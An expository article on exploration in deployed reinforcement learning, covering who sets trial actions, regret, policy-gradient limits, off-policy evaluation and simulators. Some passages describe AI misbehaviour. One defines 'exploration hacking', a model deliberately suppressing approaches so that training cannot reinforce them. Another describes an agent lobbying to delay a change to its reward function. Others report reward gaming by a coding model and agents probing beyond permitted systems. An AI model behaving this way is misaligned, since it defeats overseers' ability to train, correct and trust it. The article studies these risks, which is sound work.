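# Who controls exploration in deployed reinforcement learning, and who bears the risk of trial actions

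## What exploration is and who the parties are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting. It takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Nobody gives it a list of correct actions, so it has to try some whose results it does not yet know. Taking these trial actions, or exploratory actions, is called exploration. Exploration is live when it affects real people or systems, whether the product is on sale or still in training.

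### The learning loop

*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes GLUCOSE, a system that recommends insulin doses for the first day after heart surgery. Every hour it receives a state, a description of the patient's situation made up of more than 70 measurements, including the glucose readings of the last four hours. The action is the amount of insulin for that hour, from zero to ten units. The reward is highest, at +0.2, when blood glucose is between 140 and 180 mg/dL, and falls to −1 when it is below 70 or is 220 or above. A further term subtracts 0.001 times the square of the dose, so a ten-unit dose lowers the reward by 0.1 regardless of its effect on the patient.

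The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, writes it π(a | s). The agent is the learned system that selects actions by this rule, and its aim is a high return, the sum of present and future rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how heavily later rewards count. Desman and colleagues set it at 0.67, which gives the system a horizon of about three hours.

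In many methods, the learning algorithm then updates by comparing the return it had predicted with the reward it received plus its discounted prediction for the next state. If that sum is higher than the predicted return, the algorithm makes the action more probable in similar states, and the loop starts again. An action therefore both changes the patient's condition and determines what data the algorithm will have next.

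Desman and colleagues deliberately avoided the second effect. GLUCOSE learned offline, from the records of 5,228 patients whom clinicians had already treated, so no patient received a dose to train the algorithm. The weakness of offline learning is that old records contain little about doses that clinicians rarely gave. Doses above ten units an hour made up 2.29% of one hospital's record, which is one reason the team set its cap there. The team also chose an algorithm that penalises actions outside the data. If a better treatment lies among the rarely given doses, someone has to try it to find out.

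### Why the best-looking action is not enough

Exploitation means taking the action that looks best on the evidence so far. A learner that only exploits is called "greedy", and it can keep choosing a worse action forever.

A learner that always gives the treatment with the higher success rate so far can settle permanently on the worse one. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives an example with two treatments, one that works nine times in ten and one that works one time in ten. The learner does not know which is which, so it tries each once before following its rule. It misses the better treatment at least 1% of the time. The good treatment fails on its first trial with probability 0.1 and the bad one succeeds on its first trial with probability 0.1, so both happen together one time in a hundred. The good treatment's success rate is then zero, while the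 bad treatment's rate falls towards one in ten but never reaches zero, because it includes that first success. The learner therefore never returns to the good treatment, and more data does not help because every new result concerns the bad one.

Regret is the standard measure of this loss. It is the reward that the best action would have earned over a period, minus what the learner's own choices earned:

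regret = T × μ* − (μ of the first choice + … + μ of the last choice)

Here T is the number of rounds, μ is the average reward of an action and μ* is that of the best action. You can get the same figure by counting how often the learner took each inferior action, multiplying by that action's shortfall, and adding the results. In the example the shortfall is 0.8, so a learner stuck on the bad treatment loses about 800 successes in 1,000 patients. If this happens at one hospital in a hundred, it adds only about 8 lost successes per 1,000 patients to the average across all hospitals, so a low average doesn't rule out a severe loss at one of them.

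Exploration corrects this, but it can also give patients the worse treatment. Suppose the rule gives every fiftieth patient the treatment that currently looks worse. That would soon expose the mistake. But in the far more common case where the first impression was right, the rule keeps giving the worse treatment to 20 in every 1,000 patients, which results in 16 fewer successes. Better methods explore less as evidence builds up, but none eliminates these losses entirely.

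*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows that, in problems with finitely many possible reward patterns, a greedy learner can get stuck on a bad action exactly when there is a "decoy". A decoy is a reward pattern, consistent with the learner's prior knowledge, in which some bad action earns what it really earns but is the best one available. Results from that action fit the decoy as well as the truth, so they never expose the error. Prior knowledge can rule decoys out. If the learner knows that two treatments' success rates add up to one, finding 0.1 for one reveals 0.9 for the other without another trial. In several standard families of problems, Slivkins and colleagues found that greedy learning fails in almost every instance, though the chance of getting stuck may be very small. A varied stream of cases can also supply the missing information without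 deliberate trials, but only under some assumptions about how rewards behave.

Jedor and colleagues conclude that greedy learning is the right choice for many practical problems, even though their own example might seem to rule this out. When there are many actions, several of them nearly as good as the best, and little time, a greedy learner soon finds a good one while a method that explores deliberately is still trying the others. So a party that wants to run trial actions on people has to show that greedy learning fails on its own problem, rather than just cite the theory.

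### What changes outside a simulator

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained an insulin policy by trial and error on a "patient model", a simulator they had built from hospital records. Dangerous doses during this training harmed nobody. In internal tests, the simulator's glucose predictions were off by 2.13 mmol/L on average, a large error for a target range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L. After further checks by physicians, the team tried the system on 16 hospital patients. Their mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none had a severe low. The trial had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the system.

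On a hospital ward, a bad trial dose harms the particular patient who receives it. Slivkins and colleagues note that exploration in online services likewise burdens the current user, while the benefit goes mainly to later ones. The harm may also be permanent. Desman and colleagues list disturbed heart rhythm, poor neurological outcomes and death among the consequences of low blood sugar. Regret is a running total in which later gains can offset an early loss, but they cannot do so for a patient who has died.

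*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) included this difficulty, under the name safe exploration, among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The subject already had a sizeable literature. The paper describes the task as ensuring that exploratory actions do not have "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". For example, an office cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. The paper notes that common exploration methods make no attempt to avoid danger, because they pick actions at random or treat untried actions as promising. A coherent exploration plan followed over a longer time could do even more damage than random moves.

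Engineers often dealt with the problem by writing fixed rules by hand, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought such rules were adequate when few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but unlikely to be enough for an agent that runs a power grid. Their formulation weighs harm against the value of learning as if both fell to the same party, which is usually not the case in live exploration.

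Three years later, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) wrote in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* that researchers still trained agents mostly or entirely in simulation. They expected training to move to the real world because simulators model things like human behaviour poorly. By 2026, a company was retraining its commercial coding assistant on users' reactions several times a day. That year, agents in training and testing at AI companies also acted on outside computer systems whose owners had not consented.

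### Three settings for live exploration

The first setting is a released product that keeps learning. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its coding model Composer. Cursor serves the current model to users, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts the model and tests the result for regressions. It can release a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) as often as every five hours. Cursor uses live users because a person is much harder to simulate than the computer they are using.

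Those users also encounter the policy's mistakes. At one point Composer increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward function did not penalise code that the model never wrote. Cursor's engineers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Recommender systems can also explore, by showing an item partly to find out whether people click on it. Health apps explore too, and they often learn inside a formal trial. Oralytics, for example, prompts people at risk of dental disease to look after their teeth. Its main trial had 70 participants for 70 days each, and a learning algorithm decided daily on each person's prompts (*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, 2024). The algorithm learned from incoming data while it made those decisions (*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An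 Oral Health Clinical Trial*, 2024).

*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) covers a similar trial of reminders for people with high blood pressure who are trying to eat less salt. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a planned trial with 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients, about half of whom will get personalisation by reinforcement learning. The danger of live exploration depends on what the actions can do, and a badly timed reminder causes a moment's irritation.

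Physical systems that learn in place are a different case because they share space with people who never chose to use them. A drone that fails in a trial, for example, can come down on a passer-by. Amodei and colleagues mention robot helicopters, which may hit the ground or damage property, and industrial control systems. Bista adds data-centre cooling, a task with no natural end and so no obvious date to stop learning.

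The remaining setting is a model still in training whose tools reach real systems. A language-model agent learns by attempting tasks, which involves running commands, calling tools and editing files. The trainer scores each complete attempt, known as a rollout. Trainers normally build imitation environments for these attempts, but if an environment has internet access or a working account on a live service, a practice command can take effect on somebody's real server. There is no product yet and no customers, so the people affected will usually not know that an experiment is under way.

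### The parties

Suppose a vendor sells a hospital a dosing system like GLUCOSE, except that it keeps learning from the doses it gives.

| Party | What it does | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Selects and takes the actions | The dosing system |
| Trainer | Runs the learning algorithm; sets reward, data and exploration settings | The vendor's engineers |
| Developer | Builds the system and places it on the market | The vendor |
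| Deployer | Puts the system to use under its own authority | The hospital |
| Operator | Runs the agent day to day; sets its tasks and permissions | The intensive-care team on shift |
| Third party | Bears effects without a contract with developer or deployer | A stranger hurt as a result |

Some laws use "operator" in another sense. The patient is in the hospital's care, so she is not a third party in these terms, even if she has never heard of the vendor. If the hospital later sends the system home with patients, and one of them passes out from low blood sugar while driving and hits a cyclist, the cyclist is a third party. The agent selects the doses, but it cannot pay damages or answer a complaint, so responsibility must rest with people and organisations.

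One firm may fill several of these roles, and a role can pass from one party to another. The hospital's vendor is both developer and trainer, but Desman and colleagues expect that a system like theirs may need customising for each site or unit. If the hospital's own staff retrain it on local patients, the hospital becomes a trainer as well as the deployer and chooses the exploration settings itself. With Composer, Cursor is developer and trainer, a customer's company may be the deployer, and the programmer who sets the task is the operator. When an AI company trains an unreleased model with live tools, it is usually trainer, deployer and operator at once, and will be the developer if the model reaches the market. Almost everyone outside the company whom a trial action affects is then a third party.

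## Who chooses the trial actions: the agent or the trainer

In the hospital example, the dosing system selects every dose. Whether a dose is a trial may depend on a random setting the vendor's engineers chose, a formula that measures how little the system knows, or a plan the system has learned to follow. The engineers can switch off the random setting and the formula but have no such switch for the plan.

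### Randomness that the trainer sets

The simplest method is ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy). As Hao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, the agent takes the best-looking action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random. With K possible actions this gives:

probability of the best-looking action = 1 − ε + ε/K

probability of each other action = ε/K

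Suppose the dosing system chooses every hour among eleven doses, from zero to ten whole units, and the trainer sets ε at 0.05. Each hour, every dose other than the one that looks best has about a 0.45% chance of being chosen. Over 24 hours, a patient for whom ten units never looks best has about a 10% chance of getting ten units at least once. These trial doses are drawn at random, regardless of what they might do to her. The trainer can end the trials at once by setting ε to zero.

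In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) keeps random exploration outside the agent's planner. At each time step t, the program takes a random action with probability G(t) and otherwise takes the planner's choice. The designers write the function G, usually so that it shrinks over time. Holtman's safety proofs about the planner still hold with this addition, but he describes how to explore safely in the real world as a question that is still largely open.

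A second setting is the temperature, τ:

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ), summing over all actions b

Q(a) is the return the agent expects from action a. If two actions have estimates of 1 and 0, the worse one gets a probability of 27% at τ = 1, 38% at τ = 2 and 0.7% at τ = 0.2. As τ approaches zero, the probability of taking the best-looking action approaches 100%. The agent tries actions that look terrible less often than those that look nearly as good as the best, so using a temperature is less risky than ε-greedy if the estimates are right. Language models use the same formula to choose each token (a word or part of a word), with the network's raw scores in place of Q.

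The trainer can also pay the policy for staying varied. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

An entropy bonus adds c × H(π) to the quantity that training maximises, where H(π) is the policy's entropy and the trainer sets c. Two equally likely actions give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. Hao and colleagues warn that the bonus can pull the policy away from the original objective, and suggest reducing its influence as training goes on. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) gives a threshold for one kind of language-model training. With n possible answers, a coefficient above 1/n makes choosing uniformly at random stable, so small pushes towards any one answer die out.

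Setting c to zero has a weaker effect than setting ε to zero. It removes the bonus for varied actions, but the policy keeps the variety it has already learned. To suppress that variety, the trainer also has to lower the sampling temperature.

A higher temperature makes a single choice more random, but a trainer can't assume that it will keep a policy varied during learning, and has to measure the result. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* examines self-consistency training, in which the reward comes from agreement among a model's own answers. When the trainer uses the same temperature for sampling and for the update, temperature changes how fast the policy collapses onto one answer but not whether it does. In one example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 cut the time to collapse from 950 steps to 100. In a different set-up, a theorem in *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization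 Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) shows that high temperature raises entropy relative to ordinary training and low temperature reduces it.

Training can also move randomness from the settings into the model. *Internalize the Temperature* (2026) starts with a model whose answers have become too uniform and trains it to reproduce its own high-temperature output. The model then produces more varied answers at the ordinary temperature. A deployer who receives such a checkpoint may not know that it has been trained to vary its answers more.

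Most exploration in current language-model training is random in this way. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) describes the usual procedure for tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The trainer samples several answers to each question and raises the probability of those that score better. The variety comes from repeated sampling, and the procedure includes no step for choosing the most informative answers to try.

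### Rules that follow the agent's uncertainty

Random trials often repeat what the data already show. An alternative is to send them where the data are thin. The upper confidence bound (UCB) method adds a bonus to each action's average result and takes the action with the highest total:

score(a) = Q(a) + √(−ln k / 2N(a))

N(a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a, and k is a constant between 0 and 1 that the trainer sets. Suppose treatment A has worked for 140 of 200 patients, treatment B for 2 of 5, and k is 0.05. A scores 0.70 + 0.09 = 0.79 and B scores 0.40 + 0.55 = 0.95, so the next patient gets B, although B has done worse so far. If B's success rate stays near 40%, the rule switches back to A after about six more patients.

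Thompson sampling starts from a probability distribution over what the truth might be, given the data. It draws one possibility from that distribution and acts as though it were true. With the same two treatments, and with all success rates equally likely at the outset, B would come out ahead in about 7 or 8 draws in 100, so roughly that share of patients would get B. The share would fall as evidence against B accumulated.

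A trainer can switch off exploration in both UCB and Thompson sampling. Setting k to 1 makes the UCB bonus zero, and replacing the random draw in Thompson sampling with the average of the distribution leaves a greedy learner. But the trainer does not decide which patient gets the trial. That depends on the counts, and with UCB several patients in a row can get the treatment with the poorer record.

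Curiosity rewards change what the agent is learning to maximise:

total reward = task reward + β × novelty

Novelty can be measured, for example, by the agent's error in predicting what it would see next. Hao and colleagues report that such rewards can help greatly when task rewards are rare, but can worsen performance in ordinary environments because the agent is pursuing a different objective. Setting β to zero removes the novelty reward, but a policy that has learned to seek out unfamiliar situations may keep doing so until further training changes it.

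Researchers have begun to use these ideas to train language models. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that adds UCB-style bonuses for final answers the model has rarely produced.

All these rules depend on a good estimate of uncertainty, which Hao and colleagues call difficult to obtain in complex environments. Under these rules, the agent also treats uncertainty about an action as a reason to try it. On a hospital ward, though, a dose may be untested because clinicians thought it dangerous. The agent could instead use the same estimate to determine when to defer to a mentor.

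### Information-gathering that the agent plans

Suppose an operator asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails on one server. The agent does not know how the server is set up, so it runs a command to find out, then makes the repair. The command is a trial action because the agent runs it at least partly to learn something. In training, rollouts that began by inspecting the system succeeded more often, so inspecting first became part of the policy. The command did not come from a random draw or a novelty bonus, and the agent would still run it at a temperature close to zero.

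Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained this behaviour on purpose. Ordinary training scores each episode, meaning one attempt at a task, on its own. Their method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three attempts at the same task and lets the early ones earn credit for later success:

G = return of this attempt + γ × return of the next + γ² × return of the one after

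This γ discounts whole attempts, and Jiang and colleagues set it to 0.6. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again.

The discount factor, γ, can determine whether training favours exploration, even if the trainer never tells the agent to explore. For example, suppose an agent has two attempts at a task, and a success is worth 1 on the first attempt and γ on the second. Going straight for the goal works 30% of the time on each attempt. Using the first attempt only to investigate gives it no chance of success, but raises the chance on the second to 80%. Going straight for the goal is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 × γ, and investigating is worth 0.8 × γ. At γ = 0.6, these come to 0.43 and 0.48, so training favours investigation. At γ = 0.4, they come to 0.38 and 0.32, so training favours the direct attempt.

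Jiang and colleagues tested LaMer with a small open model on text versions of games and a simulated shopping site, where trial actions could not hurt anyone. It beat standard reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points in the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 in MineSweeper and 19 on the shopping site. The agent adapts from its written history while its weights stay fixed, and this would carry over to a live system. It can therefore keep exploring for a customer long after the trainer has stopped training it.

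The trainer cannot turn off planned information-gathering by setting an exploration term to zero, because it comes from the same weights that do the task, and a single command may serve both purposes. By contrast, ε, c, k and β each belong to a distinct piece of the program, which an engineer can remove while leaving the rest. Setting γ to zero during LaMer training removes the reward for sacrificing one attempt to help the next, but the agent can still benefit from exploring within an attempt. Penalising every action that reveals something new would penalise a MineSweeper agent for opening almost any square.

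A reward can also lead an agent to gather information when nobody intended it to. Holtman considers a factory agent that loses reward when its production forecasts are too uncertain. The penalty gives the agent a reason to gather more information, which may be welcome, but also to pressure the people around it into behaving more predictably.

### Exploration within an episode and across episodes

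Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, uses terms from fellow researcher Rohin Shah to distinguish exploration within an episode from exploration across episodes. Exploration within an episode helps the agent in its current attempt, as when it checks the server before the repair. This raises the return, so training encourages it without anyone adding it. Exploration across episodes varies the agent's behaviour between attempts so that the learning algorithm can discover what earns reward. It often lowers the return of the attempt in which it happens, so somebody has to add it deliberately, for example through ε-greedy or an entropy bonus.

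Hubinger proposed that "safe exploration" should mean improving exploration across episodes so that it does less damage to the result the trainer wants. Shah objected that the term already meant, in machine learning, that the agent makes no mistakes even by accident, and that a second meaning would cause confusion. He agreed that the accident definition is a poor fit for very powerful systems, since it takes the viewpoint of an engineer outside the system, but he thought it made good sense for current ones. An engineer who wants to train a self-driving car without a single collision knows what counts as a failure and can build that knowledge into the training.

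Hubinger questioned the word "accident". If it means a failure the model did not intend, avoiding accidents is part of making the model more capable. He was more worried about what the agent is trying to do. An agent might learn to look for a green arrow when its trainers wanted it to reach the end of the maze. It may then explore a larger maze very well, and get better at finding arrows, without ever testing whether its trainers wanted it to find them. Shah replied that an agent with real uncertainty about its objective would investigate that too. Hubinger accepted this in principle but doubted that anyone knew how to build such an agent or check that they had one.

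A researcher who had worked on Safety Gym, a set of test environments for safe exploration, expected the boundary between episodes to weaken and the two kinds of exploration to merge. LaMer supports that prediction because it joins several attempts into one trial, so the policy learns to sacrifice an early attempt. In a product that keeps learning from its users, there may be no clear boundary. Hubinger replied to the researcher that it would still matter whether the training process rewards a given piece of exploration.

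Shah's definition is better for judging the harm of a live trial, because an overdose injures a patient just as much whether it came from a random draw or a learned plan. Hubinger's distinction is more useful for deciding what to change. The trainer can directly reduce exploration that the trainer added, but lowering the randomness won't remove exploration that the reward encourages.

### Why training reinforces only what the agent tries

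The policy also limits what the trainer can teach it, and the reason lies in the policy gradient, the formula behind most current language-model reinforcement learning. Let y be a complete rollout, R(y) its reward and θ the network's adjustable numbers. The trainer wants to raise the expected reward:

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) R(y), summing over every possible rollout y

The gradient, written ∇, gives the direction in which changing θ raises J fastest. Only π_θ depends on θ, so:

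∇J(θ) = Σ R(y) ∇π_θ(y)

The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇π_θ(y) = π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y), and therefore:

∇J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) R(y) ∇log π_θ(y)

This is now an average over rollouts, weighted by how likely the policy is to produce them. Nobody can list all possible rollouts, so the algorithm samples N of them and takes the plain average:

∇J(θ) ≈ (1/N) × [R(y₁) ∇log π_θ(y₁) + … + R(y_N) ∇log π_θ(y_N)]

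Only the sampled rollouts appear in the last line, so a rollout the policy did not produce contributes nothing, however large its reward would have been.

In practice, many trainers use group-relative methods, which Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, analyse. These replace each reward with an advantage, A, which is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. If all rollouts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards teach the model nothing. In the simplest case, where the policy makes one choice and gives each option j a score z_j, the update is:

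change in z_j = (η/N) × Σ A_i × (1 if rollout i chose j, otherwise 0, minus π(j))

Here η is the learning rate. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the score of an unsampled option does not change. Its probability still can, because probabilities must sum to one. It falls if the rewarded options in the group were on the whole more probable than the others. A real network also uses the same weights for similar answers, so reinforcing one can make another more probable. Neither effect depends on the reward the unsampled option would have received.

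How often does a rare action turn up? If it has probability s, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent rollouts is:

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With 64 rollouts, an action with probability 0.01 appears at least once about 47% of the time. An action with probability 0.0001 appears about 0.6% of the time, and the trainer would need about 30,000 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to explain why models rarely produce successes whose probability is far below 1/n, where n is the number of rollouts.

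Adding rollouts to a group does not always help. Plyusov and colleagues calculate how often an update changes the policy while missing a rare correct answer. If half of all answers are correct and one rare kind of correct answer has probability 0.01, this happens with 49% of groups of two, 92% of groups of eight, 53% of groups of 64 and 0.6% of groups of 512. Very small groups often leave the policy unchanged because all their rewards are equal. Groups of eight nearly always change the policy, but they rarely include the rare answer. In a simulation with 128,000 possible actions, Plyusov and colleagues found that medium-sized groups increased the total probability of correct actions while concentrating it on fewer of them.

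Results on real models mostly agree. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) compares four training methods on a path-finding task that the starting model never solved. All four scored zero, including two that ran for about five times as long. All four learned a version of the task on which the model began with about 20% success. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing each up to thousands of attempts per question. One trained model solved 48 questions that its starting model had never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. On a hard graph-colouring task, training an earlier version of that model raised single-attempt success from 12% to 96%, although with 2,048 attempts per question it solved every question both before and after training.

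What a policy can learn in training depends largely on the habits it starts with, but the 48 new questions show that this limit is not absolute. Plyusov and colleagues also cite studies in which longer or carefully scaled training extended what a model could do. Trainers can also change what the policy tries. When Wu and colleagues trained one model on worked examples instead of using reinforcement learning, it kept or widened its range on all six benchmarks, whereas reinforcement learning narrowed it on four. Plyusov and colleagues gave less weight to questions that the model already answered well. Across a set of mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average share of problems with at least one correct answer in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%, without more rollouts.

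A harmful action, such as a destructive command, with a probability of 0.0001 per rollout will probably not appear in a test of 64 rollouts, but it would appear about 100 times in a training run of a million. If training happens to reward the action, each appearance makes the next more likely. Reward reinforced out-of-bounds probing in this way at OpenAI in 2026.

### Exploration hacking

Because the policy produces its own training data, a model could in principle steer its training by choosing what to try. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) define the term as an agent strategically altering its exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome. Under their formal definition, the policy must be able to produce the rollouts that the developer wants to reinforce, but almost never do so on at least some of the training tasks. The ability requirement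 separates exploration hacking from inability, which gives the same flat reward curve.

Exploration hacking also differs from reward hacking, which earns reward in a way nobody intended and need not be deliberate, because it is deliberate by definition and often means giving up reward. It could work because policy gradient training can reinforce a successful approach only if the model tries it. If a model lowers the probability of that approach from 0.01 to 0.0001, the chance that it appears in 64 rollouts drops from 47% to 0.6%. Jang and colleagues conclude that exploration hacking is a possible failure mode for sufficiently capable language models, though simple forms of it appear detectable.

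A failed training run is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The randomness settings also give the trainer less control than they seem to, because they act on probabilities that the model's own behaviour has already shaped.

### Which party holds each lever

Control over trial actions has to include more than the exploration settings. The reward and the time allowed influence whether investigating is worthwhile for the agent, while the action set and permissions limit what the agent can do while investigating, whatever it has learned.

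The trainer normally sets the reward function, but a deployer could also change it with an input terminal like the one in Holtman's design. The terminal lets authorised people replace the agent's reward function after they have switched the agent on. An ordinary agent might resist, because a new reward function could make its current plans worthless. In Holtman's simulated car factory, an agent that received more reward for petrol cars than for electric ones spent resources on lobbying to delay the change whenever lobbying was effective enough. The lobbying stopped when Holtman added a term that compensated the agent exactly for the reward it expected to lose.

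The table shows the usual allocation. When one company trains an unreleased model with live tools, it holds every lever in it.

| Lever | What it controls | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Which results training reinforces; any payment for novelty or for success on later attempts | Trainer; the deployer only if the design allows later changes |
| Randomness | ε, temperature, entropy bonus and the constants in uncertainty rules | Trainer during training; after release, the deployer or operator may control the temperature if the product exposes it |
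| Action set | What the agent can do at all, such as a maximum of ten units of insulin an hour | Developer; the deployer can often narrow it |
| Tools and permissions | Which accounts, files, networks and devices an action can reach | Trainer during training; afterwards the operator, within limits that the deployer sets |
| Time allowed | Number of steps and attempts, and so how much the agent can investigate | Trainer during training; operator in use |
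| Release of checkpoints | Which version of the policy reaches users, and when | Developer; the deployer if it can refuse or postpone an update |

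## Deciding whether a trial has to happen in the real world

A party that wants to know what an untried action does should first look at existing records and then try simulation, because using old records creates no new risk and mistakes in a simulator hurt nobody. It should consider a live trial only for what is still unknown after that.

### What existing records can show

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would perform, using data that a different policy collected. The standard tool is importance weighting. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, give the estimate as:

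V = (1/N) × Σ [π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)] × R, summing over all N records

In each record, x is the situation, a is the action the old policy took and R is the reward that followed. The fraction is the record's weight. It is large when the new policy would take the action much more often than the old one did, and zero when the new policy would never take it.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient records from a period when it gave a treatment to a random 2% of patients, and a new policy would give it to everyone. About 200 records are useful for evaluating the new policy, each with a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, and the other 9,800 have a weight of zero. If 120 of the 200 treated patients recovered, the estimated success rate is 120 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.6. Its standard error is about 0.054, so true rates from roughly 0.49 to 0.71 would fit the data. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights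 instead of the number of records, which lowers the standard error to 0.035. Giving the treatment to all 10,000 patients would have lowered it to 0.005.

The effective sample size measures how much usable data is left after weighting:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here it is 200, or 2% of the records. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends rejecting an estimate when this share is below 1%. A treatment that only 0.5% of patients received would fail that test.

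If the hospital never gave the treatment, every weight is zero and so is the estimate, however good the treatment is. An evaluator who looks only at the result could mistake an untested treatment for a useless one. The estimate is unbiased only if the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take, a condition called overlap. *DOLCE* (2025) explains that where overlap fails, the data contain no information about the rewards. Analysts often drop the unsupported cases, but the estimate then applies to a different group of patients.

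Overlap usually exists because somebody explored earlier. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that standard methods become severely ineffective in the extreme case, where the logging policy has no randomness. In advertising auctions, for example, the highest bidder always wins, so the logs never record what another advertisement would have earned. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) notes that business or performance constraints often rule out adding randomness.

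A party that can add randomness should choose it carefully. In a simulation by Douglas and colleagues with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 records from a policy that favoured promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records from uniformly random choices. They also show that running the new policy is not always the best way to measure it. Suppose two items succeed 90% and 10% of the time, and the new policy would show the weaker item to 90% of users. Showing it to only 75% gives the most precise estimate and raises the average success rate during the trial from 18% to 30%. But calculating that percentage requires knowing the success rates in advance, and the purpose of the trial may be to learn them.

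Calculating the weights also requires the probability with which the old policy chose each action. Douglas and colleagues can assume these probabilities are known because the designer in their setup sets them. Ordinary medical records don't include them, and clinicians may have given a treatment mainly to patients who looked sicker, without recording why. The treatment will then look worse than it is, and more records won't correct the error.

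*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains that sequences of decisions are harder still to evaluate, because the weights multiply. Suppose clinicians had an 80% chance each hour of giving the dose that a new policy would give. The chance that they matched it for all 24 hours is 0.8²⁴, or about 0.5%, so only about 47 of 10,000 patient-days are useful, each with a weight of about 212. Analysts can reduce the problem by weighting each hour's reward only for the decisions up to that hour, or by combining the weights with a model's predictions. Even so, Levine and colleagues find the method most suitable when the new policy differs only a little from the old one.

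### Why offline learning avoids unfamiliar actions

An offline algorithm, like the one behind GLUCOSE, needs an estimated return for every action it considers, including actions absent from the records. A neural network produces an estimate for any action, but its estimates for unfamiliar actions can be far too high. Because the algorithm chooses the action with the highest estimate, it tends to choose these overestimated actions. Levine and colleagues point out that a learner acting in the world would try the action, get a poor result and correct its estimate. An offline learner cannot do this, and its errors accumulate because each round of training builds on earlier estimates.

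The usual remedy is pessimism, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes as:

cautious estimate(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Γ(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the estimated return from action a in state s, and Γ is a penalty that is large where the records contain little data. The penalty reverses the upper confidence bound method, whose bonus put treatment B (2 successes in 5 patients) ahead of treatment A (140 in 200). If the algorithm subtracts the same amounts, A scores 0.61 and B scores −0.15. Even if B had worked for all five patients, it would score 0.45 and the policy would still choose A.

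Pessimism is sensible when nobody can check the estimate, but *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it makes the policy avoid poorly covered actions even if their true value is high. So when an offline policy never recommends a dose, the reason may only be that the records contain few examples of it.

Live practice can improve a policy first trained on records. Levine and colleagues cite QT-Opt, a robot system that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts and then improved considerably with further practice on real robots. They also give a theoretical reason, which is that one mistake can take a policy into an unfamiliar situation where it makes more. If a policy learns to imitate correct decisions and errs 1% of the time in familiar situations, the number of mistakes in H steps can grow with H² × 0.01, which is 5.8 for 24 steps. If an expert also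 labels the right action in situations that the policy itself reaches, the number grows with H × 0.01, or 0.24 for 24 steps. Someone has to run the policy to find those situations, though a good simulator may be enough.

### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator can predict the result of an untried action, but the prediction depends on its designers' assumptions. The difference between the simulator's behaviour and the world's is called the simulation gap. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, list its causes in robotics. Engineers cannot measure friction, mass and inertia exactly, and these change as parts wear. Camera images differ from rendered ones, and real sensors and motors have delays and noise that the simulator may lack. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, notes that the gap can also make some solutions that work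 in the world impossible to find in the simulator.

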